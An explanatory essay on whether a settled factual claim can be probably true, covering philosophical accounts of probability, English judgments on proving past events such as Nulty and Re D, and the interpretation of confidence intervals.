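# Can a Factual Claim Be Probably or Approximately True?

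## The argument, and what "probably true" can mean

A factual claim is what a declarative sentence says, for instance that it rained in Leeds on Tuesday or that a certain customer was born in 1984. It can be true or false, and people who do not know which often call it probable, sometimes with a percentage attached. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what such a percentage measures, and a die is enough to show why. Someone has thrown a fair six-sided die and put a cup over it before anyone could see the face. One player remarks that the number is probably below six, and puts the probability at five in six, or about 83%. Another player objects, in four steps:

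1. The matter is fixed. The die has landed and one face is up.
2. So the claim "the number is below six" is either true or false. Its truth value, in the usual notation, is 1 or 0.
3. So its probability is 1 or 0.
4. So "83% likely" is a mistake, and so is "70% likely" when people say it of any other fixed matter.

People usually apply this reasoning to facts about past events, mathematics and recorded data. Julius Caesar was either in Britain at some point or he wasn't, and English judges have argued in much the same way about what started a fire. The 98,765th decimal digit of pi is either zero or not, and nothing anyone does will change it. The date of birth in a customer's file is either right or wrong.

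Most of the dispute is about step 3, where a truth value becomes a probability. The mathematics of probability allows that step but does not require it. Under the standard axioms, which Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that one or the other of two incompatible things holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. A function that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one obeys these rules, and so does the function that gives each face of the die one sixth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) rejects the first function as an account of probability, on the ground that a probability must at least be able to take values between 0 and 1. Whether step 3 holds therefore depends on what "probability" means.

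### Four senses of probability

Philosophers commonly distinguish three kinds of probability: physical probability, a person's degree of confidence, and the degree to which evidence supports a claim. D. H. Mellor called these chances, credences and epistemic probabilities. Some writers identify physical probability with frequency, but it is safer to treat frequency as a fourth kind.

Chance belongs to a process in the world, whatever anyone believes about it. While the die is still in the player's hand, its chance of landing below six is 5/6. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that chances change with time and that "what's past is no longer chancy." His example is a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might begin at 42%, fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns,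 and recover to 78% by 11:45. At 11:49 the walker reaches the centre, and from then on the chance is 100%.

He derived this from a rule he called the Principal Principle. Let *A* be an outcome and *X* the proposition that its chance at a given time is *x*. A reasonable person's initial credence in *A*, given *X* and any admissible evidence *E*, should then equal *x*:

C(*A* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only through the chances, and Lewis counted history up to the time in question as admissible. Once the die has landed below six, that fact is history, so we can substitute *A* for *E*. Credence in *A*, given *A*, is 1, so *x* is 1. If the die had landed on six, the same reasoning would have given "below six" a chance of 0.

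Carl Hoefer objects to this derivation, as Eagle (2012) discusses in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*. Hoefer argues that information about how a toss came out bears directly on the outcome, so it is inadmissible by Lewis's own definition, both before and after the toss. He concludes that chances do not depend on time. Eagle thinks the dispute over admissibility merely repeats the dispute over chance. He defends Lewis's conclusion on other grounds for the actual world and worlds broadly like it, but concedes that the past could be chancy in other worlds.

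If Lewis is right, step 3 holds for chance, but it may also apply in cases where the objecting player doesn't want it to. Meacham notes in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* that Lewis also took determinism and chance to be incompatible. Suppose the laws of physics and the motion of the hand already determine how the die will fall. Gallow describes a view in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance* on which the chance is then already 1 or 0 while the die is in the air, so "five in six" was as wrong before the throw as after it.

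A frequency belongs to a run of cases. Hans Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, defined probability as the limit that a proportion approaches as the run grows longer. For this die, the proportion of throws that come up below six has a limit of 5/6. Putting a cup over one throw doesn't change that proportion, and the earlier throws in the run are just as fixed as the covered one. Someone who equates probability with frequency may still refuse to put 83% on the throw under the cup because it is a single throw, but that reason applies equally to a single throw nobody has made yet.

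Credence is how strongly a person or a system believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured it by price. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the number is below six, and a player is equally willing to buy or sell it at 83p. That player's credence that the number is below six is 0.83. Players can trade the ticket before or after the throw, and their prices must be consistent in either case. Someone willing to pay 80p for that ticket and 30p for a ticket on "six" will spend £1.10 on a pair that returns exactly £1 whatever number is under the cup, a sure loss of 10p. Credences avoid sure losses of this kind exactly when they obey the probability axioms, and philosophers call such credences coherent.

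Credences of 5/6 and 1/6 are coherent. So are 1 and 0, but a player who adopted those without looking would have to pay a full £1 for a ticket that might be worthless. To apply step 3 to credence, the objector must add that people ought to match their credence to the truth value even when they cannot find it out. That claim has some support in mathematics. The axioms of probability give every truth of logic a probability of 1. *Probability interpretations* (So8res, 2019), an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this that a perfect reasoner who knew the definition of pi could only give "the 98,765th digit is a zero" a probability of 1 or 0. This argument does not apply to the die, because logic does not determine which face is up.

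Evidential probability is how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim. The players know only that someone has thrown a fair die, which supports "below six" to degree 5/6. If someone then lifts the edge of the cup and truthfully reports that the number is even, the probability drops to 2/3, because two of the three even faces are below six. A report of "odd" would have raised it to 1. The probability changes even though the die has not moved. Timothy Williamson, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, makes the point with a proposed law of nature, which may be quite improbable on present evidence although its chance of being true is 1. If he is right, step 3 is false of evidential probability. Some philosophers doubt that evidential probabilities exist, but not because it is already fixed whether the claim is true.

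### Fixed and known

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "settled", which can mean either fixed, when the answer is determined whether or not anyone knows it, or known, when someone has established the answer. The result of the roll became fixed when the die stopped, and will become known when a player lifts the cup and looks. That player should then have a credence of 1 or 0, or something very close, but the players who haven't looked have no such reason to change theirs.

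Another of Lewis's examples shows that chance and credence can differ. You are sure that a coin tossed at noon was fair. That afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that it landed heads. You are still just as sure that the chance of heads was 50% just before noon, but your credence in heads should now be close to 100%. Without the witness's report, your credence should still be 50%, even though the toss has already happened.

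Rudolf Carnap, in *Truth and Confirmation*, made the corresponding distinction for the word "true". He compared four sentences, which in shortened form are:

1. The vessel holds alcohol.
2. The sentence "the vessel holds alcohol" is true.
3. X knows that the vessel holds alcohol.
4. X knows that the sentence "the vessel holds alcohol" is true.

The first two convey the same information, and nobody can accept one and reject the other. The last two are likewise equivalent. But the second and third differ, because there may be alcohol in the vessel without X knowing it. Carnap added that "confirmed" needs a date and "true" doesn't. Observations may confirm a claim strongly on Tuesday and less strongly by Friday, when more have come in, but it makes no sense to say that the claim was true only on Tuesday. He also saw a problem with treating the two words as synonyms. Logicians hold that either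 a statement or its negation is true. If "true" meant "confirmed", that principle would fail for most statements, including the one about the die under the cup, because neither the statement nor its negation has been confirmed.

### Three positions

Someone who accepts the four-step argument will say that claims are true or false and that only outcomes still open have probabilities. According to So8res, people who take probability to be either chance or frequency hold a similar view of mathematics and think it is nonsense to talk about the probability of a mathematical fact. This position has the merit of tying every probability to something in the world that does not vary from speaker to speaker. But one can agree with Lewis about the past without accepting it. Lewis himself thought that science needs both chance and credence and that neither can replace the other. A defender of the position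 also needs another word for the difference between the player who has looked under the cup and the one who has not, and another explanation of why 83p is a sensible price for the ticket.

Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and the physicist E. T. Jaynes also treated truth as two-valued, but for them probability measures uncertainty about anything a person does not know, whether it is already settled or still open. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, treated probability as a logic of partial belief. In *Truth and Probability*, he was willing to grant provisionally that the frequency interpretation might be more useful for science, but said this was not his real opinion. De Finetti required only that people's credences be coherent and that they revise them in the standard way when new evidence arrives. Jaynes (1990) held in *Probability Theory as Logic* that probabilities express logical inferences about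 individual cases from incomplete information.

Jaynes used the name "Mind Projection Fallacy" for the mistake of treating something in one's own mind as a property of nature. In one form, people project their imagination. In the other, they project their ignorance, concluding that an outcome is undetermined because they cannot predict it. The player who objects to "83%" makes something like the reverse inference, concluding that nobody can be uncertain about the die because it is in a definite state.

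Jaynes also gave an example of using a later observation to infer an earlier event. A counter registers events that arrive independently at a steady average rate. After an hour it has registered ten, and the question is how many came in the first half hour. That number is already fixed. Each of the ten was equally likely to fall in either half, so the probability that exactly five fell in the first is 252/1024, or about 25%. Knowing the average rate would not change this probability, even though the counts physically depend on the rate. Jaynes concluded that logical dependence differs from physical dependence.

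Critics of this position ask what makes one credence better than another. A person can be coherent and still believe absurdities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a theory that requires only coherence has no standard for credences comparable to truth for plain beliefs. Reichenbach similarly argued that because optimists expect too much and pessimists too little, a probability must be a standard for expectation rather than the expectation itself. He also argued that having no reason to favour any face of a die is not a reason to think the faces equally probable.

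Reichenbach's own proposal was to replace truth with a graded value. He constructed a probability logic in which a sentence may have any value from 0 to 1. If *b* has the value *p*, its negation has 1 − *p*. The value of "*b* or *c*" is *p* + *q* − *pu*, where *q* is the value of *c* and *u* is the probability of *c* given *b*. For example, *b* might be "a one" and *c* "a two" in throws of a die, each with the value 1/6. If both sentences are about the same throw, they exclude each other, so *u* is 0 and the result is 1/3. If they are about two separate dice, *u* is 1/6 and the result is 11/36. Ordinary logic is the special case in which the only values are 1 and 0. Other philosophers have proposed degrees of truth for a different reason, which is that words such as "bald" are vague.

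Reichenbach did not think, however, that a single throw literally has a probability. The 5/6 belongs to the run of throws, and people transfer it to the single case as a useful fiction. The player who says "below six" is making what Reichenbach called a posit. Like a gambler, the player treats a statement as true without knowing that it is, and 5/6 is the posit's weight. Reichenbach replaced truth values with weights because nobody can verify any statement about the world with absolute certainty. Even the player who lifts the cup may misread the face. In a 1938 book, he wrote that truth has its place only in an ideal science.

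Carnap agreed about the certainty but rejected the conclusion. He replied that the inference depends on the premise that a term is legitimate only if people can decide with absolute certainty whether it applies. Nobody can decide with certainty whether "alcohol" applies either, so the premise would rule out that term too, and eventually every other term for physical things. He proposed the weaker test that a term is legitimate if observations can confirm, to some degree, a sentence that applies it. "True" passes this test, because whatever confirms that the vessel holds alcohol equally confirms that the sentence saying so is true. By the same reasoning, "it is probably true that the number is below six" is a longer way of saying that the number is probably below six. Carnap's reply defends the use of the word "true" but does not address Reichenbach's further contention that working scientists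 only ever have weights to go on.

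## The cause of a fire: English judges on the probability of past events

In an English civil case, the party who has to prove a fact must prove it "on the balance of probabilities", which usually means showing that it is more likely than not. Most of the disputed facts are past events, already fixed before the trial begins, so civil judges often have to decide whether fixed matters are probable. Yet Lord Justice Toulson (2013), in *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, denied that anyone can properly express the probability of such an event as a percentage, and the two judges sitting with him agreed.

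The case began with a fire on 2 April 2005 at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes. A power cut had stopped work at about three that morning, and the shift workers had gone home leaving waste scattered over the floor. Michael Nulty, a self-employed electrical engineer, spent the early afternoon repairing the control panel of a baling machine. From about two o'clock he was the only person working in the building. He got the power back on shortly before 3.20 and went out to help with a faulty gate. The fire alarm went off at 3.55. The council, which owned the centre, sued him, alleging he had dropped a cigarette end. Nulty insisted he had smoked only in the designated area. He died before the trial, and his insurer defended the claim.

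The trial judge, Edwards-Stuart, considered three explanations: a cigarette, an intruder, and an electric arc from an old cable. He rejected the intruder. An earlier operator had removed a baler in 1996 but left its live supply cable coiled beside another machine. The cable could have started the fire only if a rat had gnawed through its hard plastic insulation, somebody had moved the bared section against metal while the power was off, and the returning current had arced and thrown a spark onto something flammable. The judge thought this a remote possibility. The cigarette seemed unlikely too, because Nulty had nearly thirty years' experience and had once trained as a firefighter. But Edwards-Stuart thought the cable very much less likely, so he concluded that the cigarette was "in law" the probable cause and found for the council.

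An explanation can be unlikely before a fire and probable after it, as some invented figures show. Suppose the probability of a cigarette fire in that building on a given afternoon is 1 in 10,000, and the probability of a cable fire is 1 in 1,000,000. Once there has been a fire, and if nothing else could have caused it, only the ratio between these probabilities matters. The ratio is 100 to 1, so the probability that a cigarette caused the fire is 100/101, or about 99%.

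### A sunken ship and an unproved cause

The calculation works only if the list of causes is complete. The insurer appealed, relying on a case in which the list was incomplete. The *Popi M*, an old cargo ship, sank in calm seas off Algeria in August 1978 after water poured into her engine room through a hole in her side. Her owners claimed on their insurance and suggested that a submarine had hit her. Her insurers blamed worn plating, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge, Bingham, found the submarine very hard to believe, but he had effectively ruled out the insurers' account of how the plating failed, so he decided that a submarine was the explanation on the balance of probabilities.

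*Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (Fraser, Diplock and colleagues, 1985) reversed that decision in the House of Lords. Lord Brandon, who gave the reasons, compared Bingham to Sherlock Holmes, who told Watson that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. Holmes's method requires a full list of possibilities, and here there was none. The ship lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole, and the plating might have failed in a way no expert had described. Brandon held that a judge in this position may say that the cause remains in doubt, in which case the party who had to prove it loses.

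If, on all the evidence, the submarine theory had a probability of 30%, the insurers' theory 2%, and some unidentified failure of the plating 68%, the submarine theory would be fifteen times as probable as the insurers' theory but still probably false. Brandon added that a judge who has found an event extremely improbable cannot sensibly then find it more likely than not. That is correct if "improbable" means improbable on all the evidence, including the fact that the ship sank, but the cigarette is a counterexample if it means improbable beforehand.

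### Toulson's objection and its sources

The council's barrister, Andrew Rigney, defended Edwards-Stuart by arguing that the balance of probabilities means a probability above 50%. Where the list of possible causes is closed, he said, the court should give each one a probability and see whether any exceeds 50%.

Toulson rejected this approach as "intrinsically unsound". He accepted percentages for future events, and thought doctors might use them to say how much smoking raises the average risk of lung cancer. But he held that nobody could properly say that "there is a 25 per cent chance that something has happened", because "Either it has or it has not." He also called percentages for past events "illusory" and warned of pseudo-mathematics. He thought the court should ask whether the case for believing that an event happened is stronger than the case for not believing it, which need not mean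 believing that it didn't happen. The council won on this test as well. Toulson held that Edwards-Stuart was wrong to state a rule of law about the least unlikely cause, but that the evidence justified his finding, and he dismissed the appeal.

Toulson's remark about the 25 per cent chance applies the argument about the die under the cup to a fire. But his reason for rejecting numerical probabilities would also rule out the comparison in his next sentence, where he wrote that a court gives the answer it believes is "more likely to be (more probably) the right answer". If a past event cannot have a probability of 25 per cent because it either happened or did not, then for the same reason it cannot be more probable than not, unless it is certain.

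He had older authority for drawing a line between past and future. In *Davies v Taylor* (1974), a woman had left her husband five weeks before a negligent driver killed him. She claimed compensation for the support she had lost, so the court had to consider whether she would have gone back to him. Lord Reid said that a court can only evaluate the chance of such an event. But for a past event, he said, "There is no question of chance or probability", since it either happened or did not, and a balance of evidence in its favour is enough to prove it. Four years earlier, in *Mallett v McMonagle*, Lord Diplock had said that when deciding what did happen, a court treats anything more probable than not as certain, but when deciding what will happen, it estimates the chances and adjusts the damages to match.

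Toulson cited *Hotson v East Berkshire Health Authority* (1987) for his remark. A thirteen-year-old boy fell from a tree and injured his hip, the hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days, and he was left with a permanent disability. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded damages for the 25% chance of avoiding disability that he had lost through the delay. The House of Lords overturned the award, holding that a finding of 75% meant in law that the fall alone had decided the outcome. The law lords thus used the 75% figure to settle what had happened, but refused to award damages in proportion to the remaining 25%. *Hotson* therefore supports a rule about damages, but gives little support to the claim that a past event has no probability short of certainty.

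The statistician David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge soon objected to the *Nulty* judgment in *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, a post on Understanding Uncertainty. He protested that by Toulson's reasoning a court could not discuss the probability that the Duchess of Cambridge's unborn baby was a girl, because the baby's sex was already determined. Some readers of the post defended the judges. One argued that they meant only that once a court has decided that something probably happened, it treats the matter as certain. That fairly describes what Diplock said, but Toulson was rejecting a way of reaching the decision, before the court has anything to treat as certain.

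### Deciding in stages

Lord Hoffmann stated Diplock's rule most starkly in *In re B (Children)*, a child protection case of 2008. He said that the law operates "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and ...". If the party with the burden of proof discharges it, the court returns a 1 and treats the fact as having happened; otherwise it returns a 0 and treats the fact as not having happened.

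Hoffmann's numbers record what the court has decided, though they look like truth values. An event that took place gets a 0 if nobody can prove it. One event may therefore have three separate numbers: its truth value, its probability on the evidence, and the court's finding. Lawyers make mistakes when they use a finding as a probability in a later calculation.

Mostyn (2014) faced this problem in *Re D (a Child)*. D was a severely ill baby who had spent her whole life in hospital and needed constant oxygen. On the morning of 2 July 2013, a nurse found her pale and short of oxygen, and concluded from the feel of the oxygen tap on the wall that it was off. Everyone in the case agreed on three possibilities. The nurse might have been mistaken and the tap on all along, a student nurse might have turned it off by accident while checking the equipment, or D's mother might have turned it off deliberately.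 The local authority wanted to take D into care, and its barrister asked Mostyn to decide first whether the tap was off, and then who had turned it off.

Mostyn used some figures, "only for the sake of example", to show what was wrong with this. He put the probability that the tap was off at 55%. If it was off, he supposed, there was a 60% probability that the student nurse was responsible and a 40% probability that the mother was. The probabilities of the three explanations are then:

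| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The tap was never off | 1 − 0.55 | 45% |
| The student nurse turned it off by accident | 0.55 × 0.60 | 33% |
| The mother turned it off deliberately | 0.55 × 0.40 | 22% |

A judge who decides in stages first finds that the tap was off, because 55% is more than half, and from then on ignores the 45% probability that it was on. The judge then compares the student nurse with the mother and finds that the student nurse did it, because 60% is also more than half. But the probability of that finding is only 33% (55% × 60%). It is about twice as likely to be false as true, and less likely than the explanation the judge discarded at the first stage. Two stages that each barely pass 50% can produce a finding with a probability just above 25%, and a third can lower it to about 12.5%.

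Mostyn considered the explanations "in parallel, rather than in series". He was only just satisfied that the tap had been off. He was not satisfied that the mother had turned it off, nor that the student nurse had. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own. Under Hoffmann's rule, however, the first becomes a 1 and the other two become 0s, which together mean that the tap was off but neither of the only two people who could have turned it off had done so.

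Mostyn later returned to the problem with the statistician Ian Hunt. In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, Hunt and Mostyn (2019) recommend applying the 0-or-1 rule only to the final question, here whether the mother had deliberately cut off the oxygen. The court did not need a separate finding about the tap, and without one there is no contradiction. They also write that deciding in stages could have led to a finding against the mother. On Mostyn's example figures, the finding would have been against the student nurse. If the 60 and the 40 had been swapped, it would have been against the mother and just as improbable.

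### Percentages on appeal

In *Re L* (2017), another judge, Francis, used percentages to decide a case. A ten-year-old girl had been strangled in her bedroom by netting from around her bunk. The local authority wanted care orders for her five brothers and sisters, and had to prove that someone had killed her. Francis put the probability of suicide at about 10%, and of accident and deliberate killing at about 45% each. He said that nobody should regard these figures as accurate. But suicide and accident together came to 55%, so a killing was less likely than not, and he dismissed the application.

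King (2018), in *A (Children)*, allowed the local authority's appeal and sent the case back for a new hearing. She quoted Toulson at length, called the use of percentages "pseudo-mathematical", and said that a judge should not add up the probabilities of the innocent explanations either. She traced the method to a 2011 judgment in which Mostyn had written that the standard of proof could never be more than a scintilla above 0.5. She also made the separate criticism that Francis, when he considered how the girl died, had given no weight to her second set of injuries, which the medical experts thought made an accident harder to believe.

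The second criticism is stronger and does not depend on the first. Francis added correctly. If the three explanations were the only ones and their probabilities were right, a killing was less likely than not. But a probability that leaves out important evidence does not measure how well all the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the other injuries were twice as likely to be present if someone killed the girl as if she died in one of the other two ways. They would then raise the probability of a killing from 45% to 62%, and the local authority would have proved its case. King could have faulted the 45% for this reason without doubting that such a figure means something.

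Hunt and Mostyn accept that their reply to her has "an element of vindicatorship". They interpret a judge's probabilities as credences. People can have credences about a coin that has already landed out of sight, so Hunt and Mostyn think it untenable to call the probability of a past event spurious. They think the rules of probability can expose mistakes like the one in *Re D*, but they do not think calculation is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

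Hunt and Mostyn also look for a better argument in King's judgment, and suggest that she wanted judges to choose the best explanation instead of calculating. Some American scholars have defended a similar method. Michael Pardo imagines a claimant whose story is 40% likely and a defendant whose story is 20% likely. Under a 50% rule the claimant loses, even though the claimant's story is twice as likely. Pardo thinks this unfair, because the claimant then bears the whole risk of the possibilities that neither side has described. Hunt and Mostyn reply that English law does require the claimant to bear that risk. The owners of the *Popi M* had the better of the two explanations on offer, and they lost because it was still improbable. Hunt and Mostyn add that nobody has said clearly what makes one explanation better or more compelling than another, other than being more likely to be true.

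### Leggatt's speech

In a speech to lawyers, *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Lord Leggatt, a Justice of the Supreme Court, said that the claim in *Nulty* and *Re A* was easy to refute (Leggatt, 2023). He asked his audience to imagine that he had tossed two coins and not shown anyone how they landed. Nobody would have trouble saying that the probability of two heads is 25%, the same figure that Toulson said a past event could not have.

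Leggatt used D. H. Mellor's division of probability into chance, credence and evidential probability. He thought Toulson meant chance, and was right that a past event is no longer a matter of chance. But he thought Toulson was wrong to conclude that it is unsound to speak of the probability of a past event, since the evidence can still support a claim about the event more or less strongly.

Here Leggatt disagreed with Hunt and Mostyn as well. Two people with the same evidence can have different credences, and he thought that a judge's findings should be justified by the evidence, not just report how strongly the judge believes something. He therefore identified the probability in "balance of probabilities" with evidential probability.

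Leggatt agreed with Toulson about the numbers, however. Coins are a special case, because people know how they behave. For most disputed events, Leggatt said, "there is no system of measurement" that could turn the strength of the evidence into a figure. A judge can reasonably say that an event is extremely unlikely, or that one account is much more probable than another. But if a judge put the probability that the tap was off at 55%, questioning would show that the figure was largely a subjective belief. This is what Leggatt took Toulson to mean by "illusory". He saw nothing unsound in Mostyn's use of figures as an illustration, but he preferred judges to avoid them because they suggest a precision that the evidence cannot provide. Stating the standard of proof in numbers is also fairly recent. The earliest example he had found was in *Davies v Taylor*, where Lord Simon said that proof on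 the balance of probabilities meant odds of at least 51 to 49. In the same case, Lord Reid denied that past events involve any question of probability.

Mostyn's reasoning survives this objection, because it needs only rough limits, not exact figures. A judge might say only that the probability that the tap was off is at most 60%, and that, if it was off, the probability that the student nurse turned it off is at most 80%. The probability that she turned it off is then at most 48%, so a finding against her would probably be wrong. *Re L* is a harder case for anyone who wants to use numbers, because the outcome depended on whether 45% should have been 51%, and Francis himself had said that his figures were not accurate.

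### The blue bus

Before the speech, Leggatt asked his audience to vote on a problem that legal scholars have argued about since 1971. In the problem, a blue bus negligently runs someone down. The only question is whose bus it was, and the only evidence is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. Has the claimant proved the case on the balance of probabilities? About two thirds of those who voted said yes.

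Leggatt sided with the minority. He agreed that, on the evidence given, it is more probable than not that the bus was the defendant's. But he thought the evidence couldn't support a finding, because too much relevant information is missing and what there is isn't specific enough. Timetables and routes, for example, could show whose buses should have been in that street at that time. Leggatt called this the adequacy of the evidence, an idea he took from John Maynard Keynes, who observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always gives it a more substantial basis. In Leggatt's view, the standard of proof determines how probable a claim must be, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inadequate. He doubted that judges ever need the burden of proof to break an exact tie, because nobody can weigh evidence precisely enough to find one.

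Leggatt illustrated adequacy with a jar of 100 marbles, some black and some white. In one version, someone draws 20 at random and 13 are black. In another, someone draws 70 and 40 are black. Leggatt said that the larger sample gives us a more substantial basis for concluding that most of the marbles in the jar are black, but makes that conclusion less probable, because only 57% of the sample is black, compared with 65% of the smaller one. Keynes's distinction is sound, but these figures do not illustrate it, because he confused the proportion of black marbles with the probability that they are in the majority. If every number of black marbles from 0 to 100 was equally likely at the start, the probability of a black majority is about 92% after the smaller sample and about 98% after the larger one. The example would have worked if the larger sample had contained 36 black marbles and 34 white,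 because the probability would then have been only about 61%, on much more evidence.

Hunt and Mostyn discuss other explanations of the blue bus case, using a version with a figure of 60%. One, which they quote from Glanville Williams, is that evidence must mark out the particular defendant from others. Another, suggested by David Enoch and Talia Fisher, is that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If another company's bus had hit the claimant, the defendant's share of the buses would have been the same, but an honest witness who had read the name on the side would probably have said something different. Hunt and Mostyn find such principles vague, but they accept that legal proof involves more than probability.

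Courts would make more mistakes by refusing such claims than by allowing them, which Leggatt did not discuss. Suppose 100 people bring claims on this evidence, and the defendant's buses caused 80 of the accidents. Judges would be wrong 20 times if they always found for the claimant and 80 times if they always found for the defendant. Leggatt thought courts should care about how often they make mistakes as well as about sharing the risk fairly between the parties. His best answer is that the burden of proof gives claimants a reason to bring better evidence, so few cases would reach a judge with only this evidence. That is a good reason for a court to refuse to make a finding, but it doesn't make the 80% figure wrong, and the one third who voted no could consistently have bet that the defendant's bus caused the accident.

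### Judgments of 2025 and 2026

Judges have continued to use percentages in medical negligence cases, where clinical trials supply the figures. Ruck Keene's *Scientifically uncertain* describes several recent examples but does not discuss *Nulty* or Leggatt's speech. In *Alexander v HCA International* (2026), a man developed severe pancreatitis after a procedure to remove a stone from his bile duct. Judge Richard Roberts first had to decide whether the hospital staff had given the man diclofenac, a drug that reduces the risk of pancreatitis. The judge found that they had not, relying on the hospital's records and rejecting the consultant's evidence, which "grew on each telling".

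The judge then used statistics to decide whether the drug would have prevented the illness. The test was whether it cuts the risk of pancreatitis by more than half. To see why, suppose that 10 in every 100 patients develop the illness without the drug and 4 in every 100 with it. If the drug never causes the illness, it would have protected 6 of those 10. A patient who fell ill without it therefore has a 60% probability of being one of the 6. Roberts found that the trials showed a large enough reduction, and the claim against the consultant succeeded.

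In another case that year, *LXLP v St George's University Hospitals*, the judge, Kimblin, was more cautious and called such ratios "a tool and not an answer". He said the statistics come from other patients and cannot show whether a particular claimant would have followed the trend. This resembles Leggatt's complaint that the evidence about the buses was not specific enough.

Neither judgment settles the argument between Toulson and Leggatt, because the percentages in them concern what would have happened if doctors had acted differently. Leggatt grouped such questions with questions of chance, for which even Toulson allowed numbers. On what did happen, trial judges must follow King's judgment in *Re A*, which is a Court of Appeal decision, but they are not bound by Leggatt's speech. Hunt and Mostyn complain that under *Re A* judges can reason with probabilities in private but can't say in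 their judgments that they relied on them.

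## A confidence interval and a primality test: a method's error rate and one result

Kimblin objected that the statistics in *LXLP* came from other patients. The same objection applies whenever someone judges a single result by how a method performs over many uses. Scientists often do this when they report a measurement with a 95% confidence interval, and cryptographers do it when they call a large number almost certainly prime. In both cases the claim is already either true or false, and mathematicians have worked out the method's error rate or an upper limit on it.

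### What the 95% describes

Suppose the readings of a laboratory balance scatter around the true weight in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram. Then 95% of readings fall within 1.96 grams of the true weight. If a technician takes the range from 1.96 grams below each reading to 1.96 grams above it, the range will contain the true weight 95% of the time. Statisticians call this range a 95% confidence interval. The technician weighs a stone and the balance shows 50 grams, so the interval runs from 48.04 to 51.96 grams. Is there a 95% probability that the stone's weight is in that range?

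Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals, wrote in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability* (1937) that the answer to such questions is "obviously in the negative". He defined a probability as a proportion within a specified set of cases. The possible readings of the balance form such a set, and 95% of them lie close enough to the true weight. But the stone has only one weight, and a proportion within a set of one can only be 0 or 1. The probability that the weight lies between 48.04 and 51.96 grams is therefore 0 or 1, and nobody can tell which without finding out the weight. Neyman said the same of the thousandth decimal of pi, which he did not know, and of the claim that Londoners' average income in 1935 was between £100 and £300.

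This is step 3 of the argument about the die, but Neyman derived it from a definition and did not claim that everyone had to accept that definition. Harold Jeffreys, who presented the paper to the Royal Society, had a theory of probability in which earlier economic knowledge could give the claim about incomes any probability between 0 and 1. Neyman thought both theories were legitimate, like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, and that choosing between them was a matter of taste, convenience and empirical facts. He objected to Jeffreys's theory on practical grounds. To calculate the probability of a quantity from data, a statistician has to start with a prior, which is a probability for each value the quantity might have. Neyman thought priors had no meaning for most quantities, because most quantities are constants, and that people seldom knew the priors that did have a meaning.

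He therefore told the practical statistician to collect the data, calculate the two limits, and state that the quantity lies between them. Someone who always does this with 95% intervals will be right about 95% of the time in the long run, even if every problem concerns a different quantity. Neyman compared the method's designer to the organiser of a game of chance, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers bet on. In 1941 he added that making the statement does not involve believing it, only deciding to "behave as if we actually knew" that the quantity is in the interval.

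Few users of confidence intervals have been so strict. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, quote psychologists who tell their readers that, in the absence of other information, the true average has a 95% probability of lying in the interval they obtained. A Psychonomic Society commentary on the paper, *Confidence intervals?*, reports that researchers find it particularly hard to accept that this is false. The complaint that Neyman's method doesn't give people what they need dates from 1934, when he first presented it and the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered aloud whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". We learn only, Bowley said, that either the quantity is within the limits or something improbable has happened, and to weigh those two possibilities we need the prior that Neyman wanted to do without.

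### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues test the common reading on an example that statisticians have used in various forms since 1939. A 10-metre-long research submarine has lost contact with its support ship, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line onto its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles rise to the surface. Each is equally likely to come from any point along the hull, independently of the other.

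One rule is to state that the hatch lies between the bubbles. That statement is false only if both bubbles come from the same half of the hull, which happens half the time. The rule therefore gives a 50% confidence interval wherever the submarine is.

The distance between the bubbles, however, gives the rescuers information about their particular interval. Each bubble surfaces within 5 metres of the hatch, so if the bubbles are *d* metres apart, the hatch must lie in a stretch of 10 − *d* metres centred midway between them. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, that stretch is only 1 metre long and lies entirely between them, so the interval certainly contains the hatch, as it does whenever the distance is over 5 metres. When they are 1 metre apart, the stretch is 9 metres long and the interval covers 1 metre of it. If the rescuers have no other information and treat every position as equally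 likely (a flat prior), the probability that the hatch lies between the bubbles is then 1/9, or about 11%. For distances up to 5 metres, the general formula is *d*/(10 − *d*).

These probabilities average out to the stated 50%. The bubbles surface more than 5 metres apart in a quarter of cases, and the interval is then always right. In the other three quarters it is right a third of the time, so it is right in 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2 of all cases.

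Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the hatch lies between the bubbles. The ticket is worth 11p when the bubbles are 1 metre apart and £1 when they are 9 metres apart. A trader who always quotes 50p, because the rule is right half the time, will steadily lose money to anyone who checks the distance between the bubbles first. The trader's mistake does not depend on the hatch already being in one definite place. Even people who are willing to assign probabilities to fixed facts should refuse to say 50% here, because the distance is evidence about this interval that the rule's overall error rate leaves out.

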